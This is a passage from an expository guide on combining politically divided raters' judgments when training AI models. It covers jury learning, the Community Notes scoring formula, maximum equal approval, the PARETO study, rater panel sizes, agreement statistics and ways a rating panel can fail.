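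But a developer can't tell from a wide range alone whether the disagreement is political. On the 70% left panel, about 25% of raters reject A and 33% reject C, so C could look like the more disputed answer even though only A divides left from right. To see the political split, the developer also needs to know which side each rater is on.

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three things a model could do with a record of people's disagreements. If a user asks whether a city should expand car-free streets, the model could cover the main positions that people hold (*Overton pluralism*). It could argue from a perspective that the user specifies, such as access for people with limited mobility (*steerable pluralism*). Or it could give each position as often as the public holds it (*distributional pluralism*). Distributional pluralism suits a simulated opinion survey but would be strange in a chatbot,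 since a user who asked once would get a randomly chosen opinion.

A developer could go further and give left-leaning users answer A and right-leaning users answer C. Approval would be 0.95 and 0.66 respectively, which no single answer matches. But people on opposite sides would then get different accounts of the same issue. Stray and colleagues argue that one source that everyone trusts is better than several conflicting sources, each trusted by its own camp.

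### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues designed a system in which the person using a model specifies whose votes should count. They built it from a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated social media comments for toxicity, with five ratings for each of 107,620 comments. The raters had also reported their politics, gender, race and other characteristics. The system works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would label a comment, using the text, the person's earlier labels and the groups they belong to.
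2. The user describes a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals.
3. When a new comment arrives, the system draws 12 raters who fit the description and predicts each one's label.
4. It averages the predicted scores, or takes a majority vote if the labels are categories.
5. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup, returns the median result and reports how often the juries differed.

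The user can change the jury without collecting new labels. For example, a community could reserve four of the 12 seats for women when a comment concerns women's rights. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, which would be a useful check on a politically sensitive label.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators' juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset's implicit jury, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jury can affect the result, but not that the new decisions were better.

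The jurors' votes are also only predictions. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for every juror. Averaging over many juries removes scattered errors, but it doesn't help if the predictions for most conservatives are wrong in the same way, which could easily happen on an issue that arose after the raters did their work. A developer should therefore have real raters from each side label a sample of new items and compare their labels with the predictions.

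Jury learning leaves the choice of jury to the user. In the minimum-wage example, a jury of six left-leaning and six right-leaning jurors would choose B, while a jury of nine and three would choose A. The advantage is that someone has to write the proportions down, so other people can object to them.

### Rules that require approval from both sides

A *cross-side rule* rewards approval from opposing sides, not just a high total. One version scores each answer by its approval on the side that approves of it less. Answer A scores 0.30, B 0.60 and C 0.66, so C wins.

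C is the right's favorite of the three answers and the left's least favorite, even though the rule that picks it sounds even-handed. Choosing C over B lowers the left's approval by 12 points and raises the right's by 6. The rule favors whichever side is harder to please, so both sides have a reason to seem harder to please than they are. Left-leaning raters who knew the rule could get B chosen by keeping their reported approval of C below 0.60.

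Multiplying the two sides' approval is a milder version. Very low approval on either side still produces a low score, but a large gain on one side can outweigh a smaller loss on the other. B beats C because it gains 12 points on the left and loses only 6 on the right. The developer can also set a minimum for each side, such as 0.50, and choose the answer with the highest equal-weight mean among those that reach it. This also selects B. A minimum seems the easiest version to explain to raters and the public, although the developer has to justify the number.

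### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known cross-side rule in daily use belongs to Community Notes, the program in which volunteers on the social network X write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the program's makers recall that many people didn't want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. The makers wanted a system that people across the political spectrum would trust.

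Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper by Stanford researchers and X staff, explain the central formula. Each rater marks a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the system models the rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the average rating across all notes and raters.
- i_u is how generous rater *u* tends to be.
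- i_n is how helpful note *n* is, apart from its political appeal.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint, as a position on a single line.
- f_n is the note's viewpoint on the same line.

The system estimates all of these numbers together from the full history of ratings, without labels for who leans left or right. This technique is called *matrix factorization*. People who tend to agree get similar values of f_u. If a rater and a note are on the same side of the line, f_u × f_n is positive, so the system predicts a good rating, and getting one counts only a little in the note's favor.

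To see how this works, treat A, B and C as notes and the approval figures as average ratings. Suppose that μ is 0.25, that all raters are equally generous, and that f_u is +1 for left-leaning raters and −1 for right-leaning ones. For note A, the system needs numbers that satisfy

0.25 + i_n + f_n = 0.95 (left)

0.25 + i_n − f_n = 0.30 (right)

Solving the equations for A gives i_n = 0.375 and f_n = 0.325. The same calculation gives an i_n of 0.45 for B and 0.42 for C. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), to appear in public a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and must also pass some further checks. B and C could therefore appear, but A's i_n is too low. If a thousand more left-leaning raters gave A the same average rating of 0.95, the equations and the result would not change.

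In this simplified case, i_n is the equal-weight mean minus μ, so Community Notes behaves more like a balanced average with a minimum score than like the rule that selects C.

The real system also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for i_n as for f_n. This matters most when only one side has rated a note. If only left-leaning raters respond to A, i_n and f_n together have to account for a rating 0.70 above the average. The total penalty is smallest when one-sixth of this (0.12) goes into i_n and the rest (0.58) into f_n, so the note fails both tests. A note supported by only one side fails however large or enthusiastic that side is.

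The penalty can also make a rating move i_n in the opposite direction from what the rater would expect. Laprevotte notes that an extra favorable rating from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can lower i_n, and Selvam and colleagues found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise it. Raters would probably find this hard to accept in a system meant to earn their trust.

### What changed when the rule changed

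Twitter (now X) used a form of majority vote until February 28, 2022. A note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said it was. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after Twitter dropped this rule.

Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule. Contributors also became less divided into two opposing camps. A measure of that division, where higher values mean a cleaner split, fell from 0.74 to 0.65, even though the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. The pattern held among contributors who were active in both periods, so new contributors don't fully explain it.

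A banner had told contributors that majority rule was ending, and some may have started rating differently because support from one side was no longer enough to decide the outcome. If so, the rule a developer chooses for combining labels could also affect which labels raters give. The study can't establish this, because the platform changed in other ways at the same time.

There is less evidence that the notes got better. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period and on average found the later ones more helpful, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

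### Coverage and speed

Most notes never appear in public. Selvam and colleagues found that by January 2025, 7.9% of all notes had "helpful" status, 4.0% were "not helpful", and 88.1% still needed more ratings. In Laprevotte's data, X published 10.7% of the notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Part of the increase may come from a second scoring model that X introduced in late 2025 for notes with few ratings.

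Publication is also slow. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours after the original post, while the half-life of reposts is about six hours. Another study put the average delay at 65.7 hours, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

Disagreement between the sides is only part of the reason. Laprevotte shows that the penalty on i_n works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that find the note no better than average. If *r* is a note's average rating after subtracting μ, the raters' generosity and their political sympathy, and *k* is the number of ratings, then

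i_n = r × k / (k + 9)

A note with 10 ratings needs an *r* of 0.76 to reach the threshold, while a note with 100 ratings needs only 0.44. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed every other check in a reconstruction of X's main model. A third of them had a high enough *r* but too few ratings. Many of these will never get enough, because interest in the post has faded.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support from both sides is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the support behind five notes that X had already published. Applying this rule to historical data added 35,945 notes. Raters X had selected at random found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's own system published (86% favorable, compared with 87%). So X could probably publish many more notes while still requiring support from both sides.

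A developer with paid raters can avoid most of this problem by assigning ten people from each side to every item, whereas Community Notes has to wait for volunteers to take an interest.

### Manipulation

Selvam and colleagues found that a small group of coordinated accounts could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings each. This result applies only to the core formula. X's full system has other defenses, and the company has added more in response to the research.

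Groups can also try to get notes voted down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status within about three hours. The account that had posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down. About a day later, the note had lost its "helpful" status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this account and one other.

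Defending against one kind of attack can make another easier. In Laprevotte's simulations, the proposed rule made it harder for a few accounts to suppress a good note but easier for them to promote a bad one.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes a filter that excludes raters whose ratings consistently differ from the final decisions. The filter probably catches vandals, but it could also exclude honest members of a small group who often disagree with both main camps. A developer that uses such a filter should check how many people it removes from each side.

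### One line for every disagreement

X's formula places every rater on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses only one dimension to avoid overfitting, since extra dimensions might pick up random patterns in sparse data, and that X expects to add dimensions as it gets more data.

The line follows whatever division best explains the ratings, which may not be political. An expert told the Oversight Board that in some countries it could separate fans of a soccer star from everyone else. A note would then need support from both fans and non-fans, but all of that support could come from one party. The Board also warns that where people are divided by religion, language and caste as well as party, a misleading note about a minority could pass because the larger groups agree on it.

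A developer that asks raters about their politics knows what its sides represent, but it can miss a division it never asked about. To check for one, it could fit a similar formula to its own labels and see whether the estimated line matches the sides it chose.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues turn the idea of cross-side approval into a definition of political neutrality for AI. Let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's approval on the two sides. The definition has two steps:

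1. Discard any answer if another one does better on one side and at least as well on the other. The remaining answers form the *Pareto frontier*.
2. From the frontier, choose the answer with the smallest imbalance between the sides, for example the smallest |s₁ − s₂|.

The result is the point of *maximum equal approval*. In the minimum-wage example, A, B and C are all on the frontier, and C wins because the two sides' approval differs by only 0.02. Without the first step, an answer with approval of 0.40 on both sides would beat C because it has no gap, even though both sides approve of C more.

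If a model could write unlimited variations of an answer, choosing the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides would give the same result as choosing the one with the highest approval from the less satisfied side. With only a few answers to choose from, the results can differ. For example, if one answer scores 0.90 with the first side and 0.62 with the second, and another scores 0.61 and 0.63, the smallest-gap rule selects the latter, although it scores 29 points lower with the first side and only one point higher with the second. For short lists of answers, it is safer to use the less satisfied side's approval.

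If neutrality is judged by approval, a model can still present persuasive evidence, because people can accept an answer as fair and learn something from it. Stray objects to defining neutrality as never changing anyone's political opinions, because a model would then have to hide good evidence, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade someone.

### What PARETO found

Stray and colleagues tested their definition with the PARETO dataset, which covers 20 US policy issues. For each issue, they took ten prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. Each prompt received eight answers. Five were ordinary responses from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT wrote the other three on instruction. Two took opposite sides, and the third gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

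Each participant read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it, and rated it on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". This produced 208,152 ratings. The table groups participants by the side they took on each issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it was the maximum equal approval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
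| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |

On each of the 20 issues, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is encouraging, but the score is an average on a five-point scale, not the share of people who agreed. "Neutral" counts as 0.50 and "agree" as 0.75, so 0.60 means mild approval at best.

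Grok's ordinary answers show why balance alone is a poor target. The two sides liked them almost equally, but there was usually another answer that both sides liked more, and Grok's were on the Pareto frontier for only 5% of issues.

The balanced answers lost less than 10% of approval on average compared with an answer that took the participant's own side, so people apparently don't insist on hearing only their own view. But the loss varied by issue, reaching 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services and 26% among conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to participants who disapproved of including the other side at all. To someone who believes that abortion kills a child, a paragraph defending it may seem like a defense of murder. Rewording the paragraph is unlikely to win them over, so developers should expect the highest approval they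 can achieve to differ between issues.

The loss also depends on which question raters are asked. When participants judged whether an answer was fair instead of whether they approved of it, balanced answers lost no more than 2% on average. A developer that wants to train a fair model should probably ask about fairness, since approval partly measures whether people like what they read.

The comparison is limited because only the GPT model wrote balanced answers. The study shows that a short paragraph for each side works well, but not that GPT would write such answers better than the other models. Participants also read each answer once and had no stake in it. They might feel differently about a chatbot they used every day.

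### Group-aware consensus at Anthropic

The same idea can apply to a model's rules instead of its answers. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed statements and voted on one another's using Polis, an online tool that groups people by their voting patterns. Anthropic used the most widely supported statements to write a list of principles, or "constitution", and trained a model on it.

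The project selected statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies together the shares of each group that agree with a statement, with a small correction for groups that cast few votes. The left × right column in the table of minimum-wage answers shows this product. If A, B and C were statements, B would rank first with 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. A simple count of votes on a 70% left panel would put A first.

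The groups came from the votes, so they don't necessarily match the political left and right. The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows. If each group's agreement is 0.80, the product is 0.64 for two groups and 0.51 for three, so a developer can't use the same cut-off for both.

This method tends to leave gaps where people disagree most. Neither statements that put the common good above individual liberty nor statements that put liberty first won enough support across the groups, so the constitution included neither position. A list of principles can omit such a question, but the trained model will still get prompts that raise it, and its answers will depend on something other than the public's votes.

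### Blandness and unpopular truths

The main objection to cross-side rules is that they reward answers that offend nobody. Such an answer may be too vague to be useful, or it may leave out a fact that one side doesn't want to hear.

Community Notes offers some support for the first concern. Poynter (2024) reported that fewer than 6% of roughly 15,000 notes became public in the three days before the 2024 US election. Only about 13% of the notes were about the election, and top-rated ones covered questions such as whether French has a word for "toes". But contributors choose which posts to write about, so the scoring rule isn't the only cause.

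The PARETO results are more reassuring. Participants gave high ratings to 42% of the balanced answers and low ratings to 4%, compared with 37% and 7% for the models' ordinary answers. Requiring *maximum* approval also discourages empty answers, since someone who wanted information is unlikely to approve of a refusal. But participants praised the balanced answers less often for being clear and concise. Blandness therefore looks manageable, and a developer can limit it by scoring helpfulness separately.

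A more serious concern is that a rule requiring agreement will hold back accurate notes that one side rejects. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. In 74% of cases, users never saw the note, though some of those notes probably just lacked ratings, as Laprevotte's analysis suggests.

The consequences can be worse for a chatbot. A post stays as it was when a note fails, but a chatbot still has to reply, so a less accurate answer may replace an accurate one that fails. Suppose an answer reporting an unwelcome but well-established finding gets approval of 0.90 and 0.35 from the two sides, while an evasive answer gets 0.62 and 0.60. The evasive answer would win on the less satisfied side's approval, on the product of the two scores and on maximum equal approval.

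Stray and colleagues reply that most disputes over facts are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. This is reasonable, but a party can also dislike an employment figure from a sound source. Their hope that each side would punish the other's misleading arguments is still untested.

*Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, points out that cross-side rules can't correct omissions either. They can only choose among the notes or answers that someone has written. If no candidate answer mentions the best evidence against a popular view, raters on both sides may fail to notice that it is missing.

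The best solution is to check accuracy first and apply the cross-side rule only to answers that pass. Raters with the relevant skills would compare each factual claim with its source and look for important omissions. Approval from the two sides couldn't overrule their findings. The check should cover only matters that a document or dataset can settle, so that it doesn't become a political veto.

Suppose C scored 0.66 among right-leaning raters because it left out an official estimate of how many workers would get a raise. The accuracy check would remove C or send it back for correction. The cross-side rule would then choose B over A. B includes the estimate, and 60% of right-leaning raters still approve of it.

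## How many raters to use and how to detect a failing panel

In the minimum-wage example, 66% of right-leaning raters approved of answer C and 60% approved of answer B. On a panel with ten right-leaning raters, that difference is less than one rater. Before applying any aggregation rule, a developer needs to know how large a difference its panel can detect.

### How large a gap a panel can detect

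Suppose each side has n raters who score an answer from 0 to 1, and the scores within each side have a standard deviation of s. The gap between the two sides' averages then has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of

standard error = s × √(2/n)

A measured gap can be distinguished from chance once it reaches about two standard errors. But if the true gap is that size, the panel will miss it about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The table assumes s is 0.3.

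| Raters per side | Standard error | Gap detected half the time | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Distinguishing a gap of 0.12 on one item from chance takes about 50 raters per side, and detecting it reliably takes about 100. Yes/no labels need even more raters because they vary more than scores on a scale. If about 60% of raters approve, s is 0.49 and the minimum rises from about 50 raters per side to about 130.

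### Many ratings from few people

A large number of ratings can hide a small number of raters. Suppose a developer has 1,000 ratings from five people who each judged 200 items. A strict rater tends to be strict throughout, so one person's ratings partly repeat the same information. Survey statisticians measure this with the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the work of Leslie Kish in 1965:

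design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person. If m is 200 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The 1,000 ratings carry about as much information as 1,000/20.9, or 48, independent ones. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so it is about 4.6 times as wide as it would be if all the ratings were independent.

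| Raters | Items each | Total ratings | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 20.9 | 48 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 40.9 | 49 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 345 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 714 |

Doubling the five raters' workload adds the equivalent of one rating. However many items a person judges, their ratings count as at most 1/ρ independent ratings, a limit that *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives for repeated ratings. With ρ at 0.1, the ratings from the three Republicans in Wang and colleagues' study of election posts count as at most 30 independent ratings in total.

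The design effect matters most when the developer wants to know how a whole political side would judge something. It matters less for comparing two answers that the same people rated, because a strict rater is strict about both.

The usual practice is to have three to five raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between a model that matched human ratings and a slightly worse one. In a dataset where the same raters judge batches of 20 comments, detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings after accounting for those batches, up from 500. In another dataset, of 350 chatbot conversations, tracking each rater across all the items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on a measure sensitive to how raters' opinions are spread.

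Some measurements need far fewer than 100 raters per item. In the same simulations, one rating per comment was best for measuring accuracy against the majority verdict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rankings were more stable when the budget went to more items instead of a second rating of each. A developer comparing the average quality of two models should usually have more items rated, but one that wants to know how a divided public sees a particular answer needs more raters for that answer.

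A cheaper option between these two is to measure the political gap for a topic instead of an item. Suppose 20 raters per side each judge the same 50 answers about immigration, with s at 0.3 and ρ at 0.1. The standard error of the average gap is then about 0.03, so a gap of 0.12 is easy to detect. This takes 2,000 ratings, compared with 10,000 if 100 raters per side judge every answer. But the developer should only average items on which it expects the gap to run in the same direction. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) shows that opposite splits on two comments can hide each other when a researcher pools them.

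They also estimate that 20 raters per comment are enough to attribute polarization to particular groups of raters. This is far fewer than 100 per side, but their method draws on patterns across a whole dataset. On a single item, ten raters per side would reliably reveal only gaps of about 0.38 or more.

Judgments by different people can be correlated too. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzes the case where every judgment is correlated with every other, as might happen if all the raters consulted one chatbot. With a correlation of 0.05, even a million ratings would give no more information than 20 independent ones. The paper found almost no such correlation among votes on the same prompt at Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, so developers should measure the correlation before assuming that it limits their panel.

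### Krippendorff's alpha

The most common summary of agreement among several raters is Krippendorff's alpha, which handles both scales and categories and allows for missing ratings. Its formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For yes/no labels, observed disagreement is the share of pairs of ratings on the same item that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items. If raters mark half of all answers as biased, shuffled pairs differ 50% of the time. If real pairs differ 20% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.60. By convention, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80.

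These cut-offs are a poor guide when a label is rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of two raters who judge the same 100 posts. One rater flags a single post and the other flags none. They agree on 99% of the posts, yet their kappa and alpha are both 0.

Alpha also depends heavily on the question. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), raters judging a set of comments had an alpha of 0.81 on whether a comment was respectful but only 0.54 on a question about status. When the same raters agree on one question but not on another, carelessness is probably not the cause of the disagreement.

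### Careless raters, vague guidelines or political disagreement

A low alpha can mean that raters are careless, that the guidelines are vague, or that the sides really disagree. The developer should replace or retrain careless raters and rewrite vague guidelines, but it should keep real disagreement in the data.

| Cause | Same rater sees an item again | Factual control items | Agreement within each side | Agreement between sides |
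|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | Often changes the label | Many errors | Low | Low |
| Vague guidelines | Often keeps the label | Few errors | Low | About as low |
| Political disagreement | Usually keeps the label | Few errors | High | Much lower |

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar pairs of answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay, every new score was within one point of the original. Yet agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was low (alpha = 0.33). Most raters seem to have had stable but different ideas of what "similar" meant.

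Raters can be less consistent on harder tasks. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), which had raters identify techniques of social influence in texts, found an average alpha of 0.44 between raters' own earlier and later labels and about 0.32 between different raters. When raters agree with themselves this little, developers can't expect much agreement between different raters.

In a more informative version, raters explain their labels and review the explanations later. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), Chew, Eckman and colleagues analyzed a dataset in which four raters labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels. Two months later, the raters judged everyone's explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A rater who rejects their own explanation probably made a mistake, while one who stands by it probably holds a different view.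 Some raters rejected their own labels far more often than others, but the item being judged made almost no difference. The task was about logic, so the study can't show how often political disagreements would remain after such a review.

**Factual control items** are questions that a document settles. Half should have answers that the left would welcome and half answers that the right would welcome, since a partisan may be careless only about unwelcome facts. For comparison tasks, the developer can include two identical answers, as the similarity study did, and see whether raters notice.

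**Agreement within and between sides.** The same overall alpha can have different causes. Suppose both sides mark half of all answers as biased. If alpha is 0.70 within each side and 0.10 between them, a large balanced panel has an overall alpha of about 0.40. If alpha is 0.40 both within and between sides, the overall alpha is also 0.40, but politics explains none of the disagreement.

*GRASP* (2023) proposes dividing a group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else, and testing the ratio against randomly formed groups. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues applied this to ratings of how offensive people found comments on cable news channels' YouTube videos, in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024). Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.18 among Democrats and 0.15 between Democrats and others. For Republicans the figures were 0.14 and 0.15, so they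 agreed with outsiders about as much as with each other. Even on political material, most of the disagreement was within political groups.

Low agreement among raters doesn't always mean they did poor work. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports alphas as low as −0.20 among three experts who rated chatbots' answers about mental health, and attributes the disagreement to different clinical philosophies.

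When agreement drops suddenly, a good first step is to compare how often each rater uses each label, which identifies who differs but doesn't show who is right. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), all three raters chose the same label only 39% of the time after a new rater joined. The new rater had marked 67% of items as stigmatizing, while the two existing raters had marked 30% and 25%.

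### Five ways a panel can fail

A panel that starts out balanced can fail later. Studies document parts of the five failures below, but there appears to be little or no research on most of them in politically balanced rating panels.

| Failure | Sign | Check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side drops out | Its share of completed ratings falls | Track completion by side and topic | Survey research on who responds; no documented case in a panel |
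| Raters defer to a colleague | Final scores land near that person's first score | Compare private first scores with final ones | Mostly reasoning |
| Token members | One person can change a side's result | Recalculate without each rater in turn | Statistical evidence; social pressure is reasoning |
| Drift after an election | Old items get new verdicts | Re-rate a fixed set of items | Evidence on practice; reasoning on elections |
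| Strategic rating | Extreme scores appear only on political items | Swap the parties named in an item | Evidence that party names matter; reasoning on strategy |

**One side drops out.** Eckman and colleagues explain that a survey becomes biased when people's willingness to respond is related to their answers. The same could happen if the conservatives who most disliked a chatbot's answers quit, leaving milder conservatives to represent the right. Eckman and colleagues describe copying the underrepresented group's remaining labels as one repair. If a side shrinks from six raters to three, copying their labels restores its weight but adds no new information. With s at 0.3, the standard error of the gap rises from 0.17 to 0.21, and copying does not lower it. Recruiting replacements is better, and the developer should compare the departed raters' old labels with those of the people who stayed.

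**Raters defer to a colleague.** In the project on hate speech in Myanmar, paired annotators raised their agreement from 69% to 93% over four rounds of training. They may have learned the task, or one member of each pair may have learned to anticipate the other; the rise in agreement is consistent with either. A developer can measure deference by calculating how far each rater's score moves during discussion. If two raters start at 2 and 10 and finish at 8 and 9, the first has moved six points and the second has moved one. When the same person barely moves on item after item, the developer should give a sample of the items to a second panel without that person.

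**Token members.** Even with their large dataset, Giorgi and colleagues couldn't get significant results for some of the smallest groups. Two conservatives on a panel of 12 might also keep quiet in a discussion because they are outnumbered, but confirming this would require comparing what they say with their private scores.

**Drift after an election.** When a new party takes office, raters who used to see criticism of the government as fair may start to see it as biased. Practice also changes raters. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, the average time per text fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9 when raters repeated the task. To distinguish the effects of practice from those of the election, the developer can have both veterans and new recruits rate the same previously labeled items after the election. If only the veterans differ from the original labels, experience is the more likely cause.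 If the new recruits differ from them in the same way, the political climate has probably changed, and the developer has to decide whether its model should change with it.

Raters who know that the less satisfied side decides the outcome have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction. To test whether a party's name affects the rating, the developer can give one version of an item to a random half of each side and a version with the parties swapped to the other half.

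There is good evidence that names can have this effect. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, had ten people classify 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos, with randomly assigned party labels. According to Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, who reanalyzed the data, attributing a statement to the Greens made raters 22 percentage points more likely to call it positive about immigration. A far-right label made them more likely to call it negative, and the names of the two center parties had no detectable effect. (The original abstract seems to state the far-right result backward.)

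These raters seem to have used the party's name to interpret ambiguous statements, which can be reasonable. They probably weren't being strategic. Swapping the party names can also make a statement false, as when "Republicans" becomes "Democrats" in a sentence about who passed a law. The check therefore works best on questions of tone or fairness.

Another possible check is to ask raters to predict the other side's labels, as Pandita and colleagues did in 2024. If left-leaning raters expect 60% of right-leaning raters to approve of an answer and only 20% do, the right-leaning raters may be exaggerating their disapproval, or the left-leaning raters may misunderstand them. Republicans in that study agreed with each other more when predicting Democrats' reactions than when giving their own. So if the raters who say they are conservative agree suspiciously often, some may be guessing what a conservative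 would say, perhaps because they lied about their politics to get the job. This is my inference, and the study didn't test it.

### Using a second panel

The most general check is to have a second panel rate a sample of the same items under the same guidelines. Its raters should come from a different vendor and shouldn't see the original labels. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) recommends a similar precaution for testing models, after finding that models often did worse on examples written by people who hadn't contributed to the training data.

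Two sound panels will still differ by chance. With ten raters each and s at 0.3, their averages on one item will differ by more than 0.27 about 5% of the time, or on about ten items in a sample of 200. The other checks also produce false alarms. A developer that runs five of them on each of 20 topics will get about five at the usual 5% threshold. Giorgi and colleagues used a statistical correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. A developer can also repeat any check that raises an alarm on fresh items before retraining or dismissing anyone.

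## How the choice of raters changes the trained model

Two panels that label the same answers differently may still produce similar models, because training combines thousands of labels and the model already has tendencies before any rater sees its answers. The direct way to measure the panel's effect is to train models on different raters' feedback and compare them.

### Separate models from liberal and conservative feedback

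*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged 1,761 prompt–answer pairs on gender-related topics. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (whether the answer recognizes the user's feelings).

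Raters' politics had no significant relationship with their ratings of toxicity, stereotypical bias or helpfulness. But conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27.9% above liberals' for sensitivity and 27.1% above for emotional awareness. (The abstract gives 27.9% for emotional awareness, but in the regression tables that figure is for sensitivity.) The gap is smaller in percentage points. If 40% of liberals agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, about 46% of conservatives would.

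The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models on each group's ratings. When comparing groups, they used the same number of ratings from each. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers.

| Groups compared | Judgment | Difference between raters | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds of a higher rating 27% greater | Liberal feedback scored 4.9 points higher |
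| White and Black | Emotional awareness | Black raters' odds of a higher rating 44% greater | White feedback scored 4.6 points higher |
| Female and male | Toxicity | Men's odds of a higher rating 18% lower | Female feedback scored 3.5 points less toxic |

All three differences between models are statistically significant. The political difference is fairly large for this experiment, since training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by only 8.3 points over no training. But the liberal and conservative models were about the same in toxicity.

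Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the model trained on their feedback scored lower on it. They may have approved of answers that GPT-4o-mini rates as cold. The experiment therefore shows that the two models differ, but not that the model trained on liberals' feedback is better at recognizing feelings. Liberal and conservative judges would have to rate both models to settle that.

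The answers that people rated may also have exaggerated the political gap. Ali and colleagues generated them under five conditions. One told the model to answer as a Republican voter, but none told it to answer as a Democratic voter. Conservatives may have liked the Republican answers more.

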